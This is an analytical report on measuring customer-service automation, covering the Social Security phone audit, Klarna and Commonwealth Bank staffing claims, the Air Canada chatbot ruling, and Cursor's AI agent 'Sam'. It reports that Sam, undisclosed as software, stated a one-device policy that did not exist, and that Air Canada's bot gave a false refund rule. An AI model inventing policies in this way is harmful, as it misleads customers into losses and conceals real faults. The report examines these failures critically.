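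According to the audit, about 25 million calls ended without service. Of these, 21.3 million count as abandoned in the queue, and nearly all the rest got a busy signal. A call also counts as abandoned if the caller is still waiting for a callback at the end of the day, because the agency cancels the callback instead of carrying it over to the next day.

Callers hung up on the automated system in another 3.8 million calls between May and September before getting a response or completing a task. Added to the 21.3 million, that makes 25.1 million abandoned calls. The audit's own breakdown gives 23 million, and the audit does not explain the difference. All these totals count calls, although the agency refers to callers. Someone who gives up twice and gets through on the third try adds two calls to the unserved total and one to the served total.

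### How a callback counts as no wait

The agency's main measure of waiting is the average speed of answer, which is meant to show how long callers wait on hold before they reach staff. If the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers a callback. A caller who accepts the first offer counts as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes.

Suppose four people call. One waits 28 minutes on hold, and the other three accept callbacks that come an hour later. The callbacks count as zero minutes of waiting, so the average speed of answer is 28 ÷ 4 = 7 minutes, although nobody reached a person in less than 28 minutes.

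The real proportions were similar. Of the 33.1 million calls that staff handled in fiscal 2025, 23.8 million (72%) were callbacks.

| Average | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of answer | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Time on hold, for callers who did not take a callback | 51 minutes | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Wait for a callback | 109 minutes | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |

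For the full year, the average speed of answer was about 15 minutes. Callers who stayed on hold waited an average of 59 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*, and the audit puts the average callback wait at 108.6 minutes. Weighting the two by the number of calls gives an average of about 95 minutes to reach staff:

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 108.6) ÷ 33.1 ≈ 95

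Waiting for a callback is easier than waiting on hold because the caller can do something else in the meantime. That is a good reason to report the two waits separately, but the callback wait still shouldn't be counted as zero.

All three averages improved over the year, and the number of calls abandoned in the queue fell from about 1.6 million in October to 911,000 in September. The audit credits staffing changes and the new phone system, which can hold more callers and automate more requests. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the phone line, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. The bot had been running since April, so the extra staff probably explain much of that drop. The inspectors did not examine how reassigning these employees affected service at the field offices.

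### Accurate but incomplete

The inspectors recalculated the monthly figures from the phone system's records to test whether they were accurate, meaning that the agency had applied its own definitions correctly to sound data. Accurate figures can still be incomplete if they leave out results that readers need to judge the service, and the agency's public figures became less complete during the year.

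In March 2025 the agency added 13 year-to-date phone metrics to its website, including the average time on hold and the average wait for a callback. By July it had removed both. It kept the average speed of answer, the total number of callers served, the number handled by automation, and a breakdown of how quickly it answered calls.

According to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, Bisignano told House lawmakers that he had overseen a redesign that gave more prominence to automated calls and less to waiting times. He called the waiting times "discouraging" and suggested that publishing them might put people off calling. It could well do so, but people also need to know how long they will wait when they decide whether to call, go online or visit an office.

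The Social Security Administration also gave its main measure a misleading name. In its press release about the audit, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), the agency announced that the "average wait time" had fallen from 30 minutes to 7. Those figures are correct for the average speed of answer, but they do not accurately describe how long people waited, much as Presto's non-intervention rate did not accurately measure automation.

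Warren told Nextgov that Bisignano had "lied about call wait times". The audit did not find that he lied, but its hold times support the complaint that the published average was far below what callers experienced.

An earlier draft of the audit included a "total wait time" that averaged between 46 minutes and more than two hours in 2025, according to Common Dreams' account of a March 2026 *Washington Post* report. The inspectors deleted the figure after the agency reviewed the draft. *Trump is Illegally Undermining Oversight of His Social Security Sabotage* (2026), a statement from the advocacy group Social Security Works, called this a violation of the inspectors' independence. The published audit still gives the hold and callback times, so readers can estimate a combined figure themselves.

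### The callers who were not surveyed

In the audit's most encouraging result, 87% of callers who answered a question in a post-call survey said the agency had resolved their issue at first contact. But the agency offered the survey only to callers who had reached a member of staff, so the figure excludes those who dealt only with automation.

This is a selection effect, because the survey covered only callers who had spoken to staff, and speaking to staff was connected to the result being measured. Staff can ask what a caller means, look up the record and correct a misunderstanding. The bot has a fixed set of answers, and its callers' outcomes were the most in doubt. A larger survey of people who had spoken to staff would make the 87% more precise, but it still wouldn't show how the bot's callers had fared.

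The missing group is large enough to change the overall picture. Suppose that the 87% holds for all 33.1 million calls that staff handled, and let *a* be the share of the 34.7 million automated calls that resolved the caller's issue. The share resolved among all callers served is then:

(33.1 × 0.87 + 34.7 × *a*) ÷ 67.8

The overall share would be 42% if automation resolved none of its calls, 68% if it resolved half, and 94% if it resolved all of them. The survey is consistent with all three results, none of which includes the 25 million calls that ended without service.

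Automation might even do better than staff on simple requests, such as replacing a card, but the agency has no comparable evidence. That gap has grown quickly as automated calls rose from about 9% of callers served in fiscal 2024 to 51% in fiscal 2025, according to the audit. The survey score could therefore have stayed stable while the service as a whole changed greatly.

The agency also says it routinely reviews transcripts of calls with both staff and the automated system, and it collects feedback on automation through its website. The website form is voluntary, covers all of the agency's services, and is least likely to reach people who phone because they can't use the website. AARP describes Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old Alaskan who was locked out of her online account while trying to update her bank details. She couldn't reach staff by phone, and she says the callback she requested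 never came. A senator's office eventually sorted out the problem.

At the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), some automated contacts end with a survey, but officials told auditors that they don't collect or review the answers. The audit, *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), by the Treasury's tax watchdog, TIGTA, covers chat services for people with unpaid tax or missing returns. The IRS had no performance measures for these services. When staff closed a live chat, they could code it as "resolved or deflected", which covered both satisfied taxpayers and those sent to another department. The auditors found problems in 29 of 206 chatbot menu paths and with 44 of 53 search terms, but they did not test the voicebots. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, asks for a measure of whether the bots resolve people's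 issues in *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*. The IRS replied that it already surveys bot users, including on whether the bot helped. TIGTA also listened to 200 recorded calls with human staff and found that 26% of callers did not receive quality service, according to the Journal of Accountancy, but no similar figure exists for the bots.

### What callers heard

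Reports from callers show how an automated call could end without solving the caller's problem. AARP phoned the Social Security line about 25 times in late 2025. When a tester asked how to estimate a benefit, the bot recommended the agency's website, and it did so again when the tester repeated the question. On other calls, it could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, or it confused retirement benefits with a separate programme for people with low incomes.

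A legal aid group in Philadelphia told AARP about a client who wanted to know whether Social Security had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment. The bot gave information about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. Other clients found that the bot treated their question as answered and hung up. If the agency's system recorded those answers as responses, the calls would have counted as served.

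John McGing, a former Social Security employee, also got stock answers when he called with a detailed question about overpayments. KFF Health News reports that the bot eventually malfunctioned and transferred him to staff. His call would therefore have counted as handled by staff, and he could have received the survey, which would not have been possible if he had given up on the bot.

Former officials told KFF Health News that the agency had tested such a bot under President Biden but held it back. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then the agency's chief information officer, said her team first wanted to clean up the policy data the bot relied on.

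These accounts can't show how often the bot failed, because people with bad experiences are more likely to contact a reporter or a legal aid group, and AARP acknowledged its test was not scientific. The legal aid group's managing attorney said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch. The agency told AARP that automation lets staff focus on more complex needs, and that it would keep refining the bot.

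### New figures in 2026

The agency has since reported much shorter waits. In August 2026, the Social Security Administration (2026) announced an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes for July and no busy signals for four months. The average for all of fiscal 2026 was 5.6 minutes, and automation handled 40% of calls, according to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026).

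The July figure could mean that staff answered almost everyone within a minute. It could also mean that 95% of callers accepted callbacks and the other 5% waited 12 minutes on hold, because 0.05 × 12 is also 0.6. The callback wait would show which explanation is closer to the truth, but the August announcement does not give it.

The agency also changed the fiscal 2024 average it measures its progress against. It used 34 minutes in August and 28 minutes in October. The October figure is close to the 27.9 minutes that Nextgov reported in 2025, and it makes the improvement look slightly smaller.

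Critics say the agency achieved its gains partly by temporarily reassigning staff, which shifts the delays elsewhere, according to ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026). Bisignano dismissed the criticism, saying that people boo at Yankee Stadium "even when they're winning".

The inspectors have also planned an audit of the automated system itself, to find out whether it recognises callers' questions and responds to them accurately. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2026 4th Quarter Office of Audit Work Plan* (2026) scheduled the audit to begin in July 2026. Earlier plans had also listed it, but no work had started. The audit would fill part of the gap left by the survey, but the agency would still have to ask callers whether the answer had solved their problem.

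## Klarna and Commonwealth Bank, where staffing followed the numbers

The Social Security Administration cited its automated calls as evidence of how many people it had served. Klarna, a Swedish bank known for letting shoppers pay later, and Commonwealth Bank of Australia went further by tying their automation figures to the number of staff they needed. Commonwealth Bank withdrew its job cuts within weeks. Klarna also changed course, but by much less than many headlines suggested.

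### What Klarna announced

In early 2024 Klarna launched a support agent built on OpenAI's technology. A month later, Klarna (2024) published these results:

| Klarna's claim | What the announcement does not state |
|---|---|
| 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats | How many ended in a handoff |
| The work of 700 full-time staff | How Klarna calculated this |
| 25% fewer repeat inquiries | The period, the channels and the customers compared |
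| Less than 2 minutes to resolve an issue, down from 11 | What counts as resolved |
| Customer satisfaction on par with staff | Whether the software and staff dealt with similar questions |

Klarna's figure of 700 full-time workers is hard to derive from its 2.3 million conversations. That works out to about 3,300 conversations a month for each worker. At 11 minutes each, they would take around 600 hours, nearly four times a normal working month. Staff can handle several chats at once, and the 11 minutes may include waiting, so 700 could still be a reasonable estimate, but nobody outside Klarna can check it.

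A conversation that the software passes to staff may save them very little time. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested Klarna's support agent in 2024, found that it recited the company's documents accurately and then quickly passed him to staff. He called it "a filter to get to customer support", according to Ivanova (2025) in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*.

The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence that customers got help, although people who give up also stop asking. Klarna also had plenty of room to improve. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later admitted that the company's phone menus and help pages had not been among the best. A good help page might have answered the questions in some of the 2.3 million conversations. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, suggests that this weak starting point is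 why other companies have struggled to match Klarna's results.

### What Klarna reversed and what it kept

In December 2024 Klarna said it had hired nobody for a year. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service and that the result was "lower quality". He said that Klarna would invest in human support and that customers would always be able to reach a person.

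Ivanova reports that Klarna had taken on only two freelance support workers, in a trial that let people choose their own hours and work remotely. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped such workers would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna used through outsourcing firms. The freelancers were therefore meant mainly to replace other human agents, not the software. A spokesperson told Ivanova that, apart from these freelancers, Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left.

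Klarna's promise that customers could reach a person wasn't entirely new either, since its 2024 announcement had already said that they could choose staff. The company lifted its hiring freeze for one kind of work and reversed its public emphasis on cost, but it kept the support agent. Its estimate of the work the software did rose from the equivalent of 700 full-time staff to 800 in May 2025 and 853 that November.

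Klarna also kept reporting that customers were as satisfied with the software as with staff. That can be true even if quality fell. Siemiatkowski said that AI often handles basic tasks more efficiently, while satisfaction with complex problems tends to be higher when a skilled person handles them. Suppose the software scores 4.0 out of 5 on simple questions, and staff score the same on the difficult ones that remain. If staff would have scored 4.4 on the simple questions, customers with those questions now get worse service.

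### Savings and a rising bill

Klarna had predicted that the support agent would improve its 2024 profit by $40 million. Its filing for a share listing reported 2024 savings of $39 million, according to The Information. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski put the savings at $60 million, Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported, but it is unclear what period this covered. If it was an annual figure, savings had grown by about half, but if it was a running total, the agent had saved only about $21 million more in 2025, a slower pace than the year before.

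Over the same period, Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose. The 2026 figures come from the results Klarna published in May (Klarna, 2026) and August (Klarna, 2026).

| Quarter | Customer service and operations | Same quarter a year earlier | Rise in cost | Rise in active customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $50 million | $42 million | 19% | 32% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $55 million | $51 million | 8% | 21% |
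| Second quarter of 2026 | $58 million | $51 million | 14% | 8% |

Cost per active customer fell in the first two of these quarters and rose by about 5% in the third. Even in the third quarter, cost fell slightly relative to the value of purchases made through Klarna, which grew by 18%. The cost line can't confirm or refute the claimed savings, because it also covers operations other than support, and because a company can spend more than last year but less than it otherwise would have.

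None of Klarna's three quarterly results announcements in 2026 updates the figures for the support agent. In the February announcement, Klarna (2026) credits AI for the company's revenue doubling since late 2022 while its number of employees fell by 49%. Computer Weekly attributes the fall to natural attrition, meaning people left and Klarna didn't replace them, while Customer Experience Dive says Klarna laid off workers. In either case, the number of employees is a poor measure of support work, because Klarna relied on thousands of outsourced staff.

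According to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, customers can still ask for a person if the software can't resolve their issue. Klarna also surveys people who contact its first-line support by phone or chat, asking whether their issue was resolved. Their answers would be a better guide to staffing than the number of conversations, provided the survey also reaches customers who dealt only with the software.

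### Commonwealth Bank's 45 roles

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. It linked 45 of them, all in customer service, to a new voice bot on its phone line. The bank said it was cutting these roles because the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

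According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, calls were in fact rising, and managers were scrambling to offer overtime and had put team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in a notice asked members to report increased workloads before a hearing on 25 August.

The bank backed down a few days before that hearing. It said its assessment that it didn't need the roles "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* also reports that the bank confirmed the decision was wrong. The bank apologised and let the affected staff choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave.

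Both sides therefore agree that the bank made a mistake over the 45 roles, but some of the facts behind it are less certain:

- **Calls.** The bank claimed a fall and the union reported a rise. According to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which relays a report in the *Australian Financial Review*, the bank conceded that workloads had increased. The bank's own statement about "business considerations" is vaguer.
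- **The status of the jobs.** Crozier describes the roles as under review, whereas People Matters says that staff had received redundancy notices.
- **The motive.** The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, accused the bank of using AI "as a cover for slashing secure jobs", as quoted in The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. If that is right, the case is weaker evidence that the bank misread its figures, because the figures were not the real reason for the cuts.

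The two accounts of the calls could both be true. Suppose staff had been taking 20,000 calls a week, and customers then began making 23,000. If the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would take 21,000. The bank could truthfully say the bot had removed 2,000 calls, even though staff were taking 1,000 more than before.

Even without any growth, 2,000 calls a week seems too few to justify 45 roles. Each role would handle 44 calls a week, or one every 51 minutes of a 38-hour week. If a call takes ten minutes of work, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, or nine full-time roles. Breaks, training and gaps between calls might raise that to about 13. The bank may have had other reasons for the number, or the calls may have been unusually long.

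Klarna equated one full-time worker with about 3,300 conversations a month, while Commonwealth Bank's figures imply about 190 calls. Phone calls take longer than chats, and staff can handle only one call at a time, but a seventeenfold difference is still large. A staff equivalent depends heavily on its assumptions, so companies should publish them with the number.

### From conversations to staff hours

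Staff workload depends on how many contacts reach staff and how long each one takes:

staff hours = contacts reaching staff × minutes per contact ÷ 60

A count of automated conversations includes neither number. The retailer with 1,000 contacts a week shows how much the results can differ. Its staff received 460 contacts with the support agent and would have received 850 without it. Suppose the 850 would have averaged 8 minutes each, but the remaining 460 average 12 minutes because the software removes mostly quick questions.

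| Situation | Contacts reaching staff | Minutes each | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support agent | 850 | 8 | 113 |
| Support agent, if the remaining cases were no harder | 460 | 8 | 61 |
| Support agent, with harder cases remaining | 460 | 12 | 92 |
| The same, after demand grows by 20% | 552 | 12 | 110 |

At a containment rate of 60%, a manager who expected 60% less work would plan for 45 staff hours a week but need 92. After demand grew, staff would work almost as many hours as they did before the software.

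The support agent would still be useful in that last case. Without it, the larger number of customers would need 136 staff hours a week, 26 more than with it. The retailer can avoid hiring, but it can't cut many existing jobs. Something similar could explain how Klarna saved money even as its bill rose.

Hard cases also need experienced staff. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had lost support workers with institutional knowledge, and that customers complained of generic answers to more complicated questions. If a company cuts experienced staff because AI now handles the easy questions, the remaining work may take even longer.

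### Failure demand

Failure demand means contacts caused by an earlier failure to help, such as a call about a refund that never arrived. Support agents can create it by giving wrong answers, and these contacts can take longer than ordinary ones because staff have to undo the mistake first. If each of the retailer's 60 returning customers needs 20 minutes instead of 12, the weekly total rises from 92 staff hours to 100.

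Automation can also hide failure demand that starts elsewhere in the company. Suppose a billing fault charges 200 of the retailer's customers twice. They all write in, and the AI agent refunds them without involving staff. The containment rate rises from 60% to 66.7% (800 ÷ 1,200), and a vendor that charges $1 per resolution earns another $200. Fixing the fault would remove all 200 contacts, but the containment rate would fall back to 60%.

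The customers in this example were better off getting their money back this way than waiting in a queue for staff. But the retailer shouldn't count the 200 refunds as a permanent saving in staff, because the fault caused them all. It should sort contacts by cause before using them in a staffing plan.

### Evidence on total workload

Two large examples suggest that each automated contact replaces far less than one staff contact. At the Social Security Administration, staff handled about one fewer call in fiscal 2025 for every eight additional calls handled by automation. On Salesforce's help site, support cases fell by about one for every eleven conversations counted as resolved.

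Neither example is a controlled comparison. At the Social Security Administration, the number of calls that staff handle also depends on how many of them are answering phones. When automation frees some of their time, they can take callers who would previously have given up, which improves service but doesn't reduce the work.

The randomised experiment on Taobao is more encouraging for automation. Customers were about as likely to contact support again with automation as without it, so repeat contacts don't always cancel out the saving. But staff were supervising the software, which is also work.

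Ivanova reports that IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 2025, and they said just one in four of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. This is only indirect evidence, because the survey covers every kind of AI project and a disappointing return could come from high software costs even where staff have less to do.

The strongest test would be to randomly leave some customers without the AI agent and compare the staff hours each group needs. A company that can't do this can at least wait to see whether staff hours fall before it cuts jobs. If the union's account is right, Commonwealth Bank was already paying overtime when it decided it could do without 45 people.

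## Air Canada and Cursor, where wrong answers ended the conversation

Commonwealth Bank had to admit its mistake within weeks because its staff and their union could see how busy the phones were. But when a customer believes a wrong answer, there is often nobody to object. Air Canada's chatbot and the support agent at Cursor, a code editor, each gave a customer a clear, complete answer that was false. Neither customer had an obvious reason to keep asking, so both conversations could have counted as successes under most vendors' rules.

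### What the chatbot told Moffatt

The facts of the Air Canada case come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could claim the reduced rate afterwards by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

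The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page on the airline's website that contradicted the reply. According to the page, the policy did not cover requests made after the customer had finished travelling.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 November 2022 | Moffatt chats with the chatbot, phones the airline and books a flight to Toronto for C$794.98 |
| 12 November | Flight to Toronto |
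| 16 November | Moffatt books the flight home for C$845.38 |
| 17 November | Moffatt applies for the reduced fare |
| 18 November | Flight home |
| 5 February 2023 | After weeks of emails, Moffatt sends the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply |
| 8 February 2023 | Air Canada admits the chatbot used "misleading words" but still doesn't pay |
| 14 February 2024 | The tribunal orders Air Canada to pay |

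On the phone, Moffatt asked how large the discount would be, and a staff member said each flight would cost about C$380. There is no evidence that the staff member said whether customers could claim the discount after flying. Moffatt had little reason to ask, since the chatbot had already answered that question.

Air Canada refused the refund because it didn't allow claims after travel. But Moffatt first applied the day before the flight home, so the request for that ticket may have been in time even under the rule on the linked page. The tribunal did not discuss this.

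### Why Air Canada lost

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, argued that Air Canada owed them a partial refund because they had relied on the chatbot's advice. The tribunal treated this as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that harms them when they rely on it. Moffatt had to show that each of the claim's five elements was more likely true than not.

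| Element | Why the tribunal accepted it |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It was selling a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The airline's own page contradicted it, and a representative had called its wording misleading |
| Air Canada made the statement negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate |
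| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | A customer has no way to know which part of a website is right |
| Relying on it caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

Air Canada's broadest defence was that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but it didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that the argument in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on the case, presents the separate-entity claim as the airline's own argument, but in the decision it is Rivers's description of what the airline's argument implied.

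The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. This was its strongest factual argument, because the chatbot's reply linked to the page with the rule. Rivers answered that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Companies install chatbots partly so that customers don't have to read policy pages, so it's hard to blame a customer for not reading one.

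Two smaller arguments failed for lack of evidence. Air Canada relied on its tariff, the document that sets out its terms for passengers, but didn't give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. It also seemed to want credit for a C$200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt denied accepting it, and the airline had no evidence otherwise.

### How much Moffatt received

Moffatt claimed C$880, based on a bereavement fare of C$380 for each flight. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the fare would have been, so Rivers accepted C$380. But he found that that fare didn't include taxes and airport charges, which Moffatt would have had to pay anyway.

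Using the fares, charges and taxes listed in the decision, the calculation is:

| | To Toronto | Home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | C$794.98 | C$845.38 | C$1,640.36 |
| Price with the bereavement fare | C$464.23 | C$505.25 | C$969.48 |
| Difference | C$330.75 | C$340.13 | C$670.88 |

The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, C$20 less than it would have without two addition errors. Its figures for the total paid (C$1,630.36) and the reduced price of the first flight (C$474.23) were each off by C$10 in Air Canada's favor. With C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

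### The same chat under today's counting rules

Nothing shows how Air Canada scored this conversation, or whether it measured resolutions at all. The table below is a reconstruction that applies current rules to a chat from 2022. It assumes the chat ended soon after the answer, without a handoff.

| Measure | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Success | No staff member joined the chat |
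| Intercom's resolution count | Assumed resolution, $0.99 | Moffatt got an answer and wrote nothing more for 24 hours |
| Zendesk's resolution count | Verified resolution if the judge passes it, otherwise contained | Moffatt wrote nothing more for 72 hours |
| Repeat contacts within seven days, as Microsoft counts them | Possible failure | Moffatt phoned the same day and applied for the refund six days later |
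| Solved case | No | The answer was wrong |

Moffatt applied for the refund after both the 24-hour and 72-hour windows had closed. He also used a separate form instead of the original chat, so Intercom would not have deducted the resolution.

Even a company that matched the application to the chat could have mistaken it for a customer following good advice, since the chatbot had told Moffatt to apply and Moffatt did. The advice was revealed as useless only when the airline refused to pay, and Air Canada didn't admit that the chatbot's wording was misleading until 89 days after the chat.

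The phone call on 11 November is ambiguous too. A chat log would not include the call, so the airline could count the chat as having avoided a staff contact even though Moffatt spoke to staff that day. But Moffatt called to ask about the price, not to complain. If the airline had counted the call as a repeat contact, it would have marked the chat as a failure for the wrong reason.

Zendesk's judge might have done better if it could read the linked page, which contradicted the reply. A model reading only the transcript would have little reason to fail the reply, since it answered the question, named the form and gave a deadline.

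Sending Moffatt to a person would have lowered the containment rate, but a staff member who knew the policy could have prevented the dispute. Instead, Air Canada had to handle a refund application, weeks of emails and a tribunal case, which it assigned an employee to defend. If each contained chat saved an airline C$10 in staff time, the C$812.02 award alone would cancel the savings from 81 chats.

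But most customers who lose a few hundred dollars this way probably don't take the company to a tribunal. They may give up after the first refusal, or never learn that the advice was wrong. A company that looks for wrong answers only after a legal claim will therefore find very few of them.

### The limits of the ruling

The decision attracted far more attention than its value as a precedent warranted. The Civil Resolution Tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind any court. Five days after the ruling, the law professor Steve Hedley shared it on a mailing list for legal scholars. He called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem "only rather superficially", though he expected many similar cases (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Later rulings and consumer laws do more to determine what companies owe their customers.

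Because Air Canada didn't file its tariff, the decision doesn't settle whether an airline's terms could protect it from a claim like Moffatt's. It also doesn't establish how much testing would count as reasonable care. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no testing to assess. A company that could show how it checked its software's answers would at least have an argument on the third element.

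The tribunal also made no finding that the chatbot used a language model. McMillan notes that it may have followed fixed rules and given a scripted reply that was wrong or out of date. The timing makes that more likely, since Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few companies had language models answering customers.

The case is therefore poor evidence of how often language models invent policies, but better evidence about measurement, because a support log looks the same whether an old script or a new model gave the wrong answer.

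### Cursor's one-device rule

The second case leaves no such doubt about the technology. In April 2025 Cursor, a product of the start-up Anysphere, began logging some customers out when they switched between computers. Fisher (2025) reports in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* that one of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", which described "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

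"Sam" was an AI support agent, and Cursor had no such rule. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the email also called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Cassie Kozyrkov, Google's former chief decision scientist, criticised Cursor for not telling customers that Sam was software.

The customer posted the answer on Reddit, where other programmers called the rule "asinine" and said they were cancelling. Many programmers use more than one computer, so the rule would have made them pay for several subscriptions. According to Fisher, the company replied about three hours later. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell wrote, "We have no such policy", and blamed "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He said customers were free to use several machines. The company had recently changed how it secured logins and was investigating whether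 this had caused the fault.

Reports differ on whether Cursor lost customers. According to The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a syndicated *New York Times* article, the support agent told several customers about the rule, and some customers cancelled. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* says only that the incident "reportedly" led to cancellations, and eWeek says some customers threatened to cancel. None of them gives the number of cancellations, and Cursor didn't answer questions from *Fortune* or the *New York Times*.

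Cursor later apologised, refunded affected customers and fixed the logouts, according to eWeek. It also began labelling support replies written by AI. A label gives customers a reason to question a surprising answer, which could lower the resolution rate if more of them then ask for a person.

### A real limit behind the invented rule

Discussions on Cursor's forum complicate the claim that there was "no such policy." In *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a reply written in the company's voice told customers that they could indeed use Cursor on only one machine at a time, but that the company wanted to support people who owned several machines and a fix should arrive within 24 hours.

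Other forum answers were different again. In *Clarification on Device Usage Limits for Cursor Pro Account*, a customer was told that two or three devices were fine, but that using them at the same time wasn't working and might get the account restricted. A reply in *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously* said that this was technically possible, but that the system might treat it as abuse and log the customer out of one device.

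These answers suggest that Cursor did have some limit on using several devices at once. Sam's rule of one device per subscription was stricter, since it would stop a customer from using Cursor on a second computer even at a different time. Sam may have exaggerated a real restriction instead of inventing one. Cursor hasn't published what information Sam had, so nobody outside the company can tell.

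Forum posts also support Truell's explanation that a software fault was to blame. In *[BUG?] Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, customers found that a single login opened more than ten sessions in version 0.48.9 but only one in version 0.48.7. Another customer reasoned that the extra sessions were probably pushing out earlier ones, which would log people out of their other computers.

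Sam could have usefully replied that the logouts might be a fault, and perhaps suggested going back to the older version. The false rule was worse than no answer because customers who believed it would think Cursor was working as intended, and so have no reason to report the problem or wait for a fix.

Sam's email wasn't the only cause of the anger. In the *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices* thread, one reply told customers not to use Cursor on several devices at once. Some customers then complained about what they called a rule or a policy, and two people said they might look for another product. Some of the reported cancellations might have happened even if Sam had not answered.

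### One mistake, many customers

A staff member who misremembers a policy usually misleads only the customers they speak to, but an AI support agent can give the same false answer to everyone who asks. Statisticians call mistakes that tend to happen together correlated errors.

Suppose 200 customers ask a company the same question, and each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. In one case, 200 staff members each answer one customer, and their mistakes are independent. In the other, an AI support agent gives all 200 the same answer.

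| | Staff with independent errors | Support agent with one answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of customers misled | 10 | 10 |
| Usual result | Between 4 and 16 misled | Nobody misled |
| Chance that all 200 are misled | Practically zero | 5% |

Both average 95% accuracy, so a buyer who compares only accuracy would see no difference. But the support agent has a one in twenty chance of misleading every customer who asks that question.

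Real cases fall between these extremes. If *n* customers ask the question, *e* is the chance of a wrong answer and *ρ* is the correlation between any two errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always happen together), the spread in the number of customers misled is:

standard deviation = √(*n* × *e* × (1 − *e*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

With 200 customers and a 5% error rate, the number of customers given a wrong answer has a standard deviation of about 3 if the errors are independent and 44 if they are perfectly correlated. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 14. So even an AI agent that varies its answers can produce much larger clusters of mistakes than staff who make errors independently.

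Staff errors aren't fully independent, because an outdated manual can mislead a whole team. Language models may also answer the same question differently each time. Marcus Merrell of the software-testing company Sauce Labs, quoted in eWeek, named these "non-deterministic results" as one of the two problems in the Cursor case. Varying answers can limit how many customers hear the same false rule, but they also make the mistake harder to find, because a manager who tries the question once may get the correct answer.

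Conflicting answers can at least warn customers that something is wrong. Someone who compared the answers on Cursor's forum would have known that the device limit was unclear. But several customers who received the same email from Sam could compare notes and conclude that the rule was real.

One error repeated to many customers is easier to correct than many separate errors. The company can fix one article or instruction, and every later customer benefits. It can also search its logs for everyone who received the wrong answer and write to them, which would be much harder after unrecorded phone calls.

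But the company has to discover the error first. In February 2023 Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, which suggests the wrong advice was still there almost three months after the chat. If the reply was scripted, other customers who asked about bereavement fares during that time probably received it too. Nobody has published how many there were.

### Cancellations are not in the resolution rate

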